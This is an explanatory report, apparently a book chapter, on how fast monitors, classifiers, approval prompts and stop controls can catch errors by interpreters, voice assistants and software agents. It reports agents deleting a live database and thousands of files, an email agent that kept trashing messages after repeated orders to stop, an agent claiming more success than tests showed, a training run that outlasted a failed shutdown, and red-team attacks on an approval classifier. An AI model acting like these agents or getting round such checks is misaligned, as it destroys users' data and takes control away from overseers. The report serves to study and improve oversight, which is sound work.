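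A single number may not capture the delay listeners experience. In *Modeling Perceived Promptness in Simultaneous Interpreting from Quality, Structure, and Timing Signals* (2026), two senior interpreters rated 622 segments of human interpreting between Chinese and English. How well they thought an interpreter kept up depended on when the output started and also on its other qualities.

### Accuracy compared with interpreters

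In the Warsaw test in June 2025, two interpreters accredited by the European Union, two students and two commercial systems worked in parallel on a Polish introduction, an English lecture and a question session. In samples totalling 2,073 words of the original, Korybski and colleagues counted 11 errors by the accredited interpreters, 27 by the students, and 53 and 51 by the machines. The machines also made a larger share of serious errors. The lecturer described a couple who take a Japanese woman's child away, after which she kills herself. In one machine version, they "receive the Japanese" and "he commits suicide". The other system read a punctuation mark aloud as "Dot". The test included only one pair of professionals, so it can't show how a typical interpreter compares, but a gap of nearly five to one is too large to dismiss.

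In February 2026, Ding ran a larger comparison of interpreting from English into Chinese. Fourteen professionals and 12 advanced students interpreted a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Ding gave the same recordings to five commercial systems, including those in Microsoft Teams and Tencent Meeting. Two experienced interpreters scored the results, counting five minor errors as one major error, so a version with five major errors and ten minor ones scores 7.

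The best system scored 7.0 on both halves of the prepared speech, better than 22 of the 26 people on the first half and 21 on the second. On the interview, the best machine score was 14.4 for each half, better than the scores of 3 people on the first and 10 on the second. The professionals averaged 7.9 and 9.1. Machines are already competitive on at least some prepared speeches. Because Ding used only one speech and one interview, the difference between the two results might be partly due to the speakers, or to the interview's faster pace of 170 words a minute compared with 140.

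The best system and the best interpreters made different kinds of error even where their scores were close. On the second half of the speech, the system made four major errors of meaning, while the eight best interpreters averaged 1.2. Those interpreters averaged more than ten minor omissions each, including items dropped from lists, and the system made none. Ding points out that an omission leaves listeners with less information, whereas a distortion gives them wrong information with no sign that it is wrong. Similar scores can therefore carry different risks. Ding did not test listeners' understanding, so it is unclear how much worse distortions are in practice.

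Some distortions occurred because the systems failed to use context. Amodei said that progress in AI had been a constant "march", and four of the five systems translated the word as the month of March, which no interpreter did. When Amodei thanked the interviewer "for having me" and the interviewer replied "Not at all", the system that did best on the speech merged the two remarks into one thanking somebody for not making the speaker attend in person.

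Ding's scoring favoured the machines because it counted only the final text on the screen. A wrong word that a system had shown and then replaced did not count against it, whereas the interpreters could not withdraw anything they had said. A synthetic voice reading the same captions as they first appeared might well have scored worse. Ding's results are therefore a better guide to captions than to spoken machine interpreting. The Warsaw test is older, but closer to the real conditions of spoken machine interpreting.

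Ding also traced where the machines' errors began. All five systems displayed an English transcript beside the Chinese. In the second half of the prepared speech, between 62.5% and 87.9% of each system's major errors followed a mistake in the transcript, such as "raw computing power" recognised as "real computing power". A person who knew only English could have spotted many of these and warned the audience. In the first half of the interview, only 18% of the major errors by the system that had done best on the speech followed a transcript mistake. The Chinese can be wrong even when the transcript is correct, as with the word "march", so a monitor would need to know both languages to catch the rest.

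## Voice and chat assistants checked while they answer

Unlike a machine interpreter, which cannot get far ahead of the speaker, a chat or voice assistant usually composes its answer much faster than anyone can read or hear it. A monitor can therefore stop a harmful sentence before the user reads or hears it. Whether it succeeds depends on when the developer releases the answer and how much of it the monitor needs to see.

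### Three ways to release an answer

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chat products normally show each token as soon as it is ready. To check an answer, a developer can hold it until a monitor has checked the whole thing, release it in chunks that the monitor has already checked, or keep showing tokens immediately while a monitor runs in parallel and can cut the answer off.

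In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how long checking takes, using answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. Their monitor takes 36 milliseconds per check. If the assistant writes 40 tokens a second, the three methods compare as follows.

| Method | Wait for the first words | Harmful text that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 4.04 seconds | None, if the monitor catches it |
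| Release checked chunks | 0.29 seconds | Any in the chunks before the one the monitor flags |
| Release at once, check in parallel | 0.03 seconds | The same, plus the flagged chunk and one or two more tokens |

Checking in chunks does not have to slow the rest of the answer. If the assistant stops writing during every check, the 16 checks add 576 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues instead let it write the next chunk into a hidden buffer during each check. At 40 tokens a second, a chunk takes 250 milliseconds to write, which is longer than a check takes, so only the final check adds any delay. At 320 tokens a second, the assistant writes slightly faster than the monitor can check, and the added delay rises to about 100 milliseconds.

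Checking an answer in chunks gives less protection when the harm comes only from several chunks combined. If the monitor flags the fourth chunk, the user has already received the first three. Holding the whole answer until it has been checked avoids this, but people in conversation typically leave about 0.2 seconds between turns, and a voice assistant that stayed silent for 4 seconds would seem to have lost the connection. A wait of 0.29 seconds is close to the normal gap, although speech recognition and the synthetic voice add further delays.

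OpenAI advises developers to make the agent wait for checks on a user's request when starting early would be too costly or risky, and to run the checks in parallel when speed matters more. The same reasoning applies to checks on the agent's answers, where a parallel check may be good enough for rude language but not for a customer's private address.

### Reading ahead of the voice

Suppose an assistant generates text at *g* words a second and speaks it at *p* words a second, starting both at the same time. After *t* seconds it has generated *gt* words, which take *gt*/*p* seconds to say. The voice has been speaking for *t* seconds, so the text is ahead of it by

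*gt*/*p* − *t* = (*g*/*p* − 1)*t* seconds of speech.

With *g* = 50 and *p* = 2.5, the lead is 19*t*. After one second, the assistant has generated 50 words, or 20 seconds of speech, and the user has heard one second. In the latency budget, this lead works as a hold that doesn't make the user wait. Unlike an interpreter, the monitor can spend the whole lead checking, because the text is already complete.

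The lead starts at zero, so the first words have the least protection. A shop's voice assistant might begin, "Good news, we can refund the full nine hundred pounds to your card today", when the customer paid ninety. The word "nine" is ready after 0.16 seconds and the voice reaches it after 2.8 seconds, so a monitor that compares amounts with the order has 2.64 seconds to detect the error, decide and stop the voice. For an error in the third word, it would have only 0.74 seconds. A sensible compromise is to hold just the first sentence until it has been checked. Generating its 14 words takes 0.28 seconds and a check like Yu and colleagues' takes another 0.04, and by then the assistant can be well into the next sentence.

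OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes a monitor that reads ahead in this way. By default, it checks the transcript every 100 characters and again at the end, and it can often cut off unsafe speech before the user hears it. A hundred characters is about 18 words, or 7 seconds of speech. At 50 words a second, generating that text takes 0.36 seconds, so the monitor would check the wrong refund more than 2 seconds before the customer heard it.

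Some models produce speech directly, without writing text first, but they can still have a lead. OpenAI's realtime models work this way, and OpenAI tells developers that its server produces audio faster than real time. The lead disappears when a model has to listen while it speaks and adjust to what the user does, because it then produces each moment of speech just as it is due. Then *g* equals *p*, and the formula gives zero however long the answer is. If the model worked in slices of a tenth of a second, a monitor would have about that long to check each slice and would have no access to the next word. A check every 100 characters would first run after 7 seconds, when the customer had already heard "nine hundred pounds". A half-second buffer would help a little, but it would delay every reply by more than twice the usual gap between speakers.

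Speech can also be harmful in ways that its transcript does not show. *AudioGuard* (2026) lists imitations of a real person's voice, sexual content in a child's voice, and sounds that are not words. A monitor that reads only the transcript would miss most of these. Yu and colleagues tested their monitor only on text and expect audio to be harder because harmful sound may have no clear sentence boundaries.

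### How early a monitor can decide

Most of the delay in detection comes from waiting for more of the answer, because the first few words seldom show what the rest will contain. Computing time adds little. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for the streaming monitors they tested.

Monitors trained only on complete answers do badly at judging unfinished ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a model on complete answers and tested it on unfinished ones. The largest version missed 1.6% of harmful answers but stopped 36.8% of harmless ones. They trained their own Streaming Content Monitor on answers with a label on every word. To save labeling effort, they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. The monitor scores each token as it arrives and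 stops the answer once it has scored a set number as harmful. On average, it decided after 18% of the tokens.

The harmful answers in Li and colleagues' data averaged about 416 words, so a monitor that steps in 18% of the way through does so after about 75 words, or 30 seconds of speech. In a chat window, all 75 words would already be on the screen. But an assistant that writes 50 words a second produces them in 1.5 seconds, and a voice reading the answer aloud would have said only about four words by then. The same monitor can therefore stop a spoken answer after the user has received far fewer words than in chat.

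Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, looked for the token at which an answer turns harmful. They had several models continue each harmful answer from every token. They marked a token as the turning point if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or doubtful and another model judged the text up to that token to be unsafe. The resulting monitor raises an alarm only after two suspect tokens in a row. In 86% of 813 harmful answers, it first raised the alarm in the sentence that human annotators had chosen as the turning point. It was about two points less accurate than a sister model that reads complete answers. It did worse when the text included the assistant's reasoning, where it caught 66.8% of harmful cases within 128 tokens.

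Kavumba and colleagues trained their monitor, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful an unfinished answer is likely to become. They generated 16 continuations of each unfinished answer and used their average harmfulness as the training target. StreamGuard can therefore stop an answer that is still harmless but likely to become harmful. On the same 813 answers, it missed fewer cases than Qwen3Guard. Kavumba and colleagues counted an alarm as on time if it came by the end of the first harmful sentence, so without a buffer the user might still see nearly all of that sentence. In 91% of the answers, the first harmful sentence was the opening one, when a voice assistant's text is least far ahead of its speech.

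Yu and colleagues' monitor, SentGuard, judges an answer at the end of each sentence and was also trained on unfinished answers. On one test set, this training raised the share of harmful answers caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%. A model that judges complete answers well does not necessarily catch harmful ones early. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with no special training, was nearly as accurate as SentGuard on complete answers, but across five test sets it caught an average of 66% of harmful ones within two sentences, compared with SentGuard's 90.5%.

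A fifth monitor, ResponseGuard, appears in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026). It gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, so it is fast enough to check every sentence. The table uses the largest versions of Qwen3Guard, StreamGuard and the Streaming Content Monitor.

| Monitor | How early it decided | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
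| Streaming Content Monitor | After 18% of tokens on average | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | On time in 89.9% of harmful answers | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | On time in 92.6% of harmful answers | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| SentGuard | Within two sentences in 90.5% | 9.5% by that point | 7.4% |
| ResponseGuard | At the first sentence over its threshold | 5.0% | 28.5% |

These figures can't be used to rank the monitors, because the tests differ. Li and colleagues tested the Streaming Content Monitor on answers from the same collection they had trained it on, which probably inflated its score. Qwen3Guard caught an average of 70% of harmful answers within the first two sentences in Yu and colleagues' tests, but was on time in 90% of cases in Kavumba and colleagues' tests. Part of that gap is due to the two-sentence limit, because a monitor has nothing to flag by then if an answer becomes harmful only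 in its fifth sentence.

All five monitors look for harmful kinds of content, such as violence or advice on self-harm. None would flag a false statement about a refund of nine hundred pounds, because its wording is ordinary. To catch the error, a monitor needs access to the order.

### The cost of false alarms

*FreoStream* (2026) attributes many false alarms to checking an answer before it is complete. For example, a reply about a poison may first describe its effects on the body and then explain how to get help. A monitor that has seen only the first part may well stop the reply before the user learns how to get help.

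The more often a monitor checks an answer, the more likely it is to stop a harmless one, because a single alarm ends the answer. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sentences will stop about 8% of harmless 16-sentence answers, if its errors are independent. Requiring more evidence before stopping an answer can reduce these false alarms. When Li and colleagues raised the number of harmful tokens needed to trigger an alarm from 1 to 10, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%. However, the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%, and the monitor had to wait longer before acting. They suggest a low number for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

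Harmful answers are much rarer in ordinary use than in these tests. If 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, a monitor with SentGuard's rates catches about 90 of them within two sentences and interrupts about 730 harmless ones. With ResponseGuard's rates, it catches 95 and interrupts about 2,800. Monitors would probably interrupt fewer harmless answers in practice, because several of the test sets deliberately include harmless answers that look dangerous. ResponseGuard also uses a low threshold to intervene early, and a higher one would stop fewer harmless answers but miss more harmful ones.

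A second check could remove many of the false alarms. When ResponseGuard set aside the half of cases it was least sure of, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. A slower, more careful monitor would need to check the uncertain cases. Chat users would have to wait for that check, but a voice assistant that generates text 19 seconds ahead of its speech could finish it while speaking sentences that had already passed. This would not help with the first sentence.

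### How a voice assistant stops

Voice assistants already need a way to stop mid-answer, because users talk over them. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* describes how the system cancels the current answer and starts a new one when it detects the user's voice. The system then has to remove the part of the old answer the user did not hear, so the model can respond sensibly to a question like "what was that last thing?"

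Interrupting a spoken answer requires tracking how much of it has played. In some types of connection, OpenAI's server controls the audio output, so it tracks playback and removes the unplayed audio automatically. In another, the developer's software plays the audio, so it must stop the sound and report to the server where it stopped, for example after 1.5 seconds. If it only cancels the answer on the server, the user may keep hearing audio that has already arrived. For a safety monitor, the stopping time *s* therefore includes the time needed to silence the user's device.

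Developers can also check what the user said before the assistant answers. OpenAI lets them turn off automatic replies for this purpose, which adds some delay. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* documents a tool that checks a transcript of each user turn and, if it finds a problem, cancels the reply and substitutes a spoken warning. Checking the user's words may prevent some bad answers, but it cannot catch a mistake the assistant makes in answering an innocent question.

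### Repair after a cut-off

If the user hasn't yet seen or heard an error, the assistant can try again. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues tested this by holding the latest 40 tokens in a buffer. When Qwen3Guard flagged a passage as unsafe, the system deleted it and generated another, up to five times. The share of answers that a judge model rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and the answers also became more useful. The average added delay was 70 tokens, or 1.75 seconds at 40 tokens a second. Most of the test requests were harmful, so the average delay in ordinary use should be much shorter.

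*Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a small monitor reads the model's internal state while the model writes and can interrupt it to start a repair. The design borrows from brain research and resembles the inner loop that Levelt proposed for human speech. Both arrangements make disguised repairs, which are harmless as long as the faulty text never left the buffer.

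The refund error is harder to correct if the voice stops just after "nine hundred pounds", because the customer has heard a complete offer and has no sign that it was wrong. A stock phrase such as "I can't help with that" would not help either, since the customer still wouldn't know which part of the answer to disregard. The assistant needs to retract the wrong amount and give the right one: "Sorry, I said nine hundred pounds. The refund is ninety pounds." This correction takes 4.4 seconds to say.

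To say this, the model needs an accurate record of what the customer heard. OpenAI's system deletes the transcript of an answer when it cuts the audio short, so the model does not treat unheard words as spoken. The deletion may not always work. In an undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a developer complained that the transcript still contained 5 to 10 seconds of speech the user never heard. An assistant with such a record might apologise for something it did not say aloud, or refer to an explanation it never finished.

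The record can also contain too little. OpenAI lets developers delete items from the conversation history. If a developer deletes a flagged answer as a precaution and the customer then asks, "Didn't you just say nine hundred?", the model has no record of the answer and may wrongly answer no. It would be better to keep the words the customer heard and add a note that they were wrong. Human reviewers need this record too. OpenAI's software keeps no final transcript of an interrupted answer and does not store the audio in its history by default, so unless developers save their own copy, reviewers will have the poorest records of the answers that most need checking after the fact.

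It is uncertain how well explicit corrections work, even with a perfect record, because none of these studies tested whether users absorbed them. Psychological experiments on misinformation give some reason for doubt, since people often keep relying on a claim after hearing and understanding the correction. A plain figure like a refund is probably easier to replace than an explanation, but the customer must still be on the line to hear the correction. If the assistant has already paid out the nine hundred pounds, correcting the sentence will not bring the money back. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* likewise warns developers that a software agent's actions may be complete before a parallel monitor flags them.

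## Software agents that act on live systems

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The deletion took 9 seconds, which left no time for concurrent monitoring. Two months earlier, an agent emptying the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta, had worked slowly enough for her to watch it and object, but her messages did not stop it, and she had no working stop control.

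### A database deleted in 9 seconds

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service used for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, rented from the cloud provider Railway, that held PocketOS's live data.

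| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume and its backups in 9 seconds |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive in a public post |
| Saturday morning | Customers arrive to collect cars, and the rental firms have no record of them |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still cannot say whether it can recover the data, and PocketOS is running on a three-month-old backup |
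| Monday 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but they were only text for the model to read, and nothing checked the command itself. Railway's API, through which programs send it commands, carried out the deletion as soon as it received a valid access token. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. He complains that every Railway token has this power. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose. A token without access to the live volume would have prevented the loss, whatever the agent tried.

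An approval prompt might not have helped, because the command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, which does not show whether the data is live. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation of its own error is weak evidence of the cause, but a busy developer could easily have made the same guess.

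PocketOS eventually recovered everything. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement, and Hoodline (2026) reports that Railway told ABC News its engineers had used off-site disaster backups. But the recovery came too late for Saturday's customers, and Crane had already spent a day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS may have been lucky. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

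Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, and it has since extended this to deletions made by programs. For a deletion like this one, *T* has therefore gone from about zero to two days. Crane raised the alarm within 10 minutes, which would have been well inside the new window.

### An inbox that kept emptying

Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage her email. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then gave it access to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so.

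Yue's real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent condensed the conversation to make room. This step, called compaction, dropped her instruction to wait. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation and describes her screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to move old emails to the trash.

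Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes a message she sent the agent afterwards, in which she said it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". The commands moved emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she could probably restore them. It is unclear how many she lost or got back.

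Yue went from asking what was happening to ordering a stop in about a minute. Most of the delay was *s*, the time needed to stop the agent, which was roughly two minutes plus the run to the computer. If the agent trashed 20 emails every 5 seconds, it would have trashed another 240 with each extra minute. It seems that the agent received her messages as more conversation and that they could not interrupt a command. A stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation, for example by cutting off its access to the mail account, much as a trading firm's kill switch blocks an algorithm's orders.

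The agent also had permission to delete emails, although it only needed to read them to make suggestions. With read-only access, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

Some agents can act so fast that their actions have to be checked beforehand, because a user can't press stop in time. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At nearly 480 files a second, a user who needed 10 seconds to notice and press stop would have lost nearly 4,800 files in that time.

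### Rules in a file and rules in software

Fixed rules are the fastest check, because a program can compare a command with a list almost instantly, and the result is the same every time. A program can also enforce a rule even if the model ignores it, whereas a rule in a text file works only if the model follows it.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared the two approaches using four coding agents. In some runs, a program called a gate stood between the agent and the system and refused forbidden requests. The gate stopped requests that agents actually made, refusing them in 5 of 90 steps, and on one task it refused the same agent seven times. With a neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. These numbers do not show how much a written rule helps, because the agents mostly stayed within bounds anyway and the study's preset analysis was inconclusive.

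Whoever writes an enforced rule has to foresee what might go wrong, and can easily make the rule too loose. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to allowing nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

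### A model that judges each action

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read or search run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also run without one, because version control keeps the earlier versions and a person can review the changes later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier before it runs.

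The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision about whether to block the action. If it decides to block, it considers the case again, reasoning step by step. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it into a bad decision.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. The quick verdict alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. But the second look also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate of the full process could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

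If an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous, the classifier at these rates stops about 8 of the 10, along with 40 harmless actions. The false alarms are tolerable because the session continues after a refusal. The agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode asks a person, or ends the process if nobody is available.

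In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. A request to "clean up" a set of code changes, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Nobody at PocketOS had asked for anything like a deletion, so a classifier of this kind would have had good grounds to block it.

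A classifier can also fail because a command does more than its wording suggests. In one test in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the user asked Claude Code to run a deployment tool that also overwrote the project's source code. In another, a routine database update also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both, since the user had asked for those commands. *Shall We Approve?* proposes running each command in a sandbox first and giving the approving model a short report of what changed. Given this report, the model refused both commands. The agent then completed the tasks safely, in the second case by making a backup and running only the update.

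Approval with this evidence took a median of 3.2 seconds and less than 6.4 seconds in 95% of cases. Both times are shorter than the 9 seconds at PocketOS, but the agent still has to wait for the decision before sending a command that can't be cancelled, as was the case with Railway. Rehearsing a command also requires a realistic copy of whatever it acts on, which is easy to make for a folder of files and much harder for a database held by another company.

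Published miss rates vary widely with the test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to get past auto mode, and Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the classifier. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test with a miss rate of 81%. The test's 128 scenarios were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had permitted, and Anthropic says this kind of judgement is hardest for its classifier. Many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which are never sent to the classifier. Such edits are easy to reverse, but only until a live system starts using the files.

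### People who approve each action

A person who approves each action can, in principle, use knowledge that no classifier has, such as which database a customer depends on. In practice, users approve almost every prompt. Anthropic's first account of auto mode put the share at 93%, and its August 2026 figure is 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a careful person would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all of them were safe.

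An experiment gives better evidence of carelessness. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew the firm was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode refused the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%.

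A person who clicks through every prompt adds very little to a reasonably good classifier. Auto mode missed only 6 of the commands that the testers stopped, and it stopped 800 that they approved. Using both checks would have caught 943 commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic and others call this approval fatigue. Some of the decline could have another cause, since people who approve everything without reading may get through more prompts. The testers also had less at stake than a developer whose own database is at risk, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its product outperforms people. But such effects could be large without closing a gap of 75 percentage points.

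Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

People are more critical when they have something larger to judge. Users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of the rejected plans must have been rejected over taste rather than safety, but the rejections show that people read the plans. This helps explain why Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people in an experiment caught just 13.6% of dangerous commands. Someone reviewing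 one important change is in a very different position from someone who has already answered dozens of prompts that day.

The model now handles most work. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Reading the logs afterwards

A complete log can be too long to read. In the tests in *Shall We Approve?*, the raw record of what a command did had a median size of 62.5 kilobytes, roughly as much text as a 10,000-word article, while the report of its effects took up 0.9 kilobytes. The agent's own summary is even shorter but less reliable. In one final message in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, an agent claimed more success than hidden tests of its code supported.

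The table compares the four checks, using the timings from *Shall We Approve?* and the error rates from Anthropic's two accounts.

| Check | When the answer comes | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced rule | Almost at once | Any that its author did not foresee | Any that the rule covers |
| Model that judges each action | After about 3 seconds | 11% in the experiment, 17% of 52 real cases | 0.4% |
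| Person who approves each action | After seconds, or hours if the person is away | 86% in the experiment | Not measured |
| Review of logs | Minutes to months after the action | Depends on the record and on who reads it | None |

Log review doesn't slow the agent or block harmless work, but Crane would have learned nothing from it beyond what was already obvious from the missing database.

### From the alert to the stop

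Large AI developers also use automated monitors that alert staff when an agent's activity looks wrong, but the alert itself does not stop the agent. Under a procedure OpenAI announced in August 2026, monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run.

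Making the pause a fallback is sensible because unsure staff do not have to argue for stopping. But the process can take an hour, and an agent that acts once a second takes 3,600 actions in that time. The stop can also fail. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in a September 2026 training incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

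People can also receive an alert in time and still make the wrong decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during an evaluation, and that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop it. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In the latency budget, a wrong decision to continue extends *c* until somebody reconsiders. The staff's decision probably looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, because staff who stopped every run at the first alert would get little done if most alerts were false.

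### How developers supervise agents

Developers who use agents at work have to fit supervision around their other tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents every day. It describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits for the agent and planning the task with it before it acts, monitoring it while it acts, and reviewing its work afterwards.

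The developers wanted efficient oversight and accepted that it would not be perfect. They found the agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Tests can only check for problems that somebody thought of, and tests of the code would not normally reveal that the agent had deleted a database while working.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and all of them had experience with agents. The interviews therefore can't show how common these habits are. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to find supervision harder, which seems likely.

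In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that working with agents makes people worse at overseeing them. A user has to pursue their own goal while also judging the agent's actions, and the agent produces commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. The user begins to approve prompts out of habit. Since the agent does most of the work, the user also loses track of what it is doing and gets less practice at the task, which leaves them poorly prepared to step in when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues take this last point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it in 1983 as an irony of automation.

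They add that the damage could spread through training. Developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach later models that the approved behaviour was acceptable.

Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about habitual approval, at least within a single session. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less direct, because much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. There is also some evidence against such a loss, since experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. At least some people therefore seem to get better at supervision with practice.

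Mitchell and colleagues want developers to make people pause at important moments and to design displays that help them catch up with what an agent has done. They also suggest rotating supervisors, as interpreters do every 20 or 30 minutes. Rotation relies on each new supervisor starting out attentive. Anthropic's figures give some reason to doubt that it would be enough on its own, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

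### Small tasks and a final review

A person may not need to watch every step if the agent does a small task on a copy of the project and someone reviews the result before it goes live. Anthropic reports that agents at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, run overnight and produce finished code changes for engineers to review in the morning. If the agent cannot change anything outside its copy, the morning review is a form of prior approval, because nothing takes effect until an engineer accepts it. The engineer also sees one complete change instead of many separate approval prompts.

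PocketOS seems to have met the first condition. The task was routine and belonged to the staging environment, where mistakes are supposed to do no harm. But the agent's token also worked on the live volume, and the database was gone before anyone could have reviewed the finished task.

Yue had also first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well for weeks. The fault appeared only when the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, so the test could not reveal it. Good results on small tasks don't show that an agent will handle larger ones, and they may also make a person less watchful when the task grows. In another case, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season of television, erasing months of work.

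The reply therefore holds only if the agent's access is as limited as its task. With a token for staging alone, the agent at PocketOS could at most have deleted the test data and lost someone an afternoon's work. Some tasks, such as answering customers' emails or issuing refunds, require access to a live system, and a review at the end would come after the effects. For these tasks, a developer can let the agent take reversible steps freely and ask a person to approve only the irreversible ones. If those are 0.8% of actions, the share that Anthropic found among its customers' agents, a session of 500 actions would produce about four prompts, few enough for somebody to read each one properly. The software still has to identify which actions are irreversible. The company that runs the live system is often best placed to label them. Railway's documentation, for example, already warned that deleting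 a volume was permanent.

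## Automated trading, with limits, halts and cancelled trades

Trading programs send orders far faster than a person could approve them, so brokers and exchanges check the orders at several points. Software tests each order before it leaves the firm, and staff watch the trading as it happens. An exchange can also pause the market for a few seconds or cancel some trades afterwards. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in one morning because it did not adequately check the orders coming from a faulty program.

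### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

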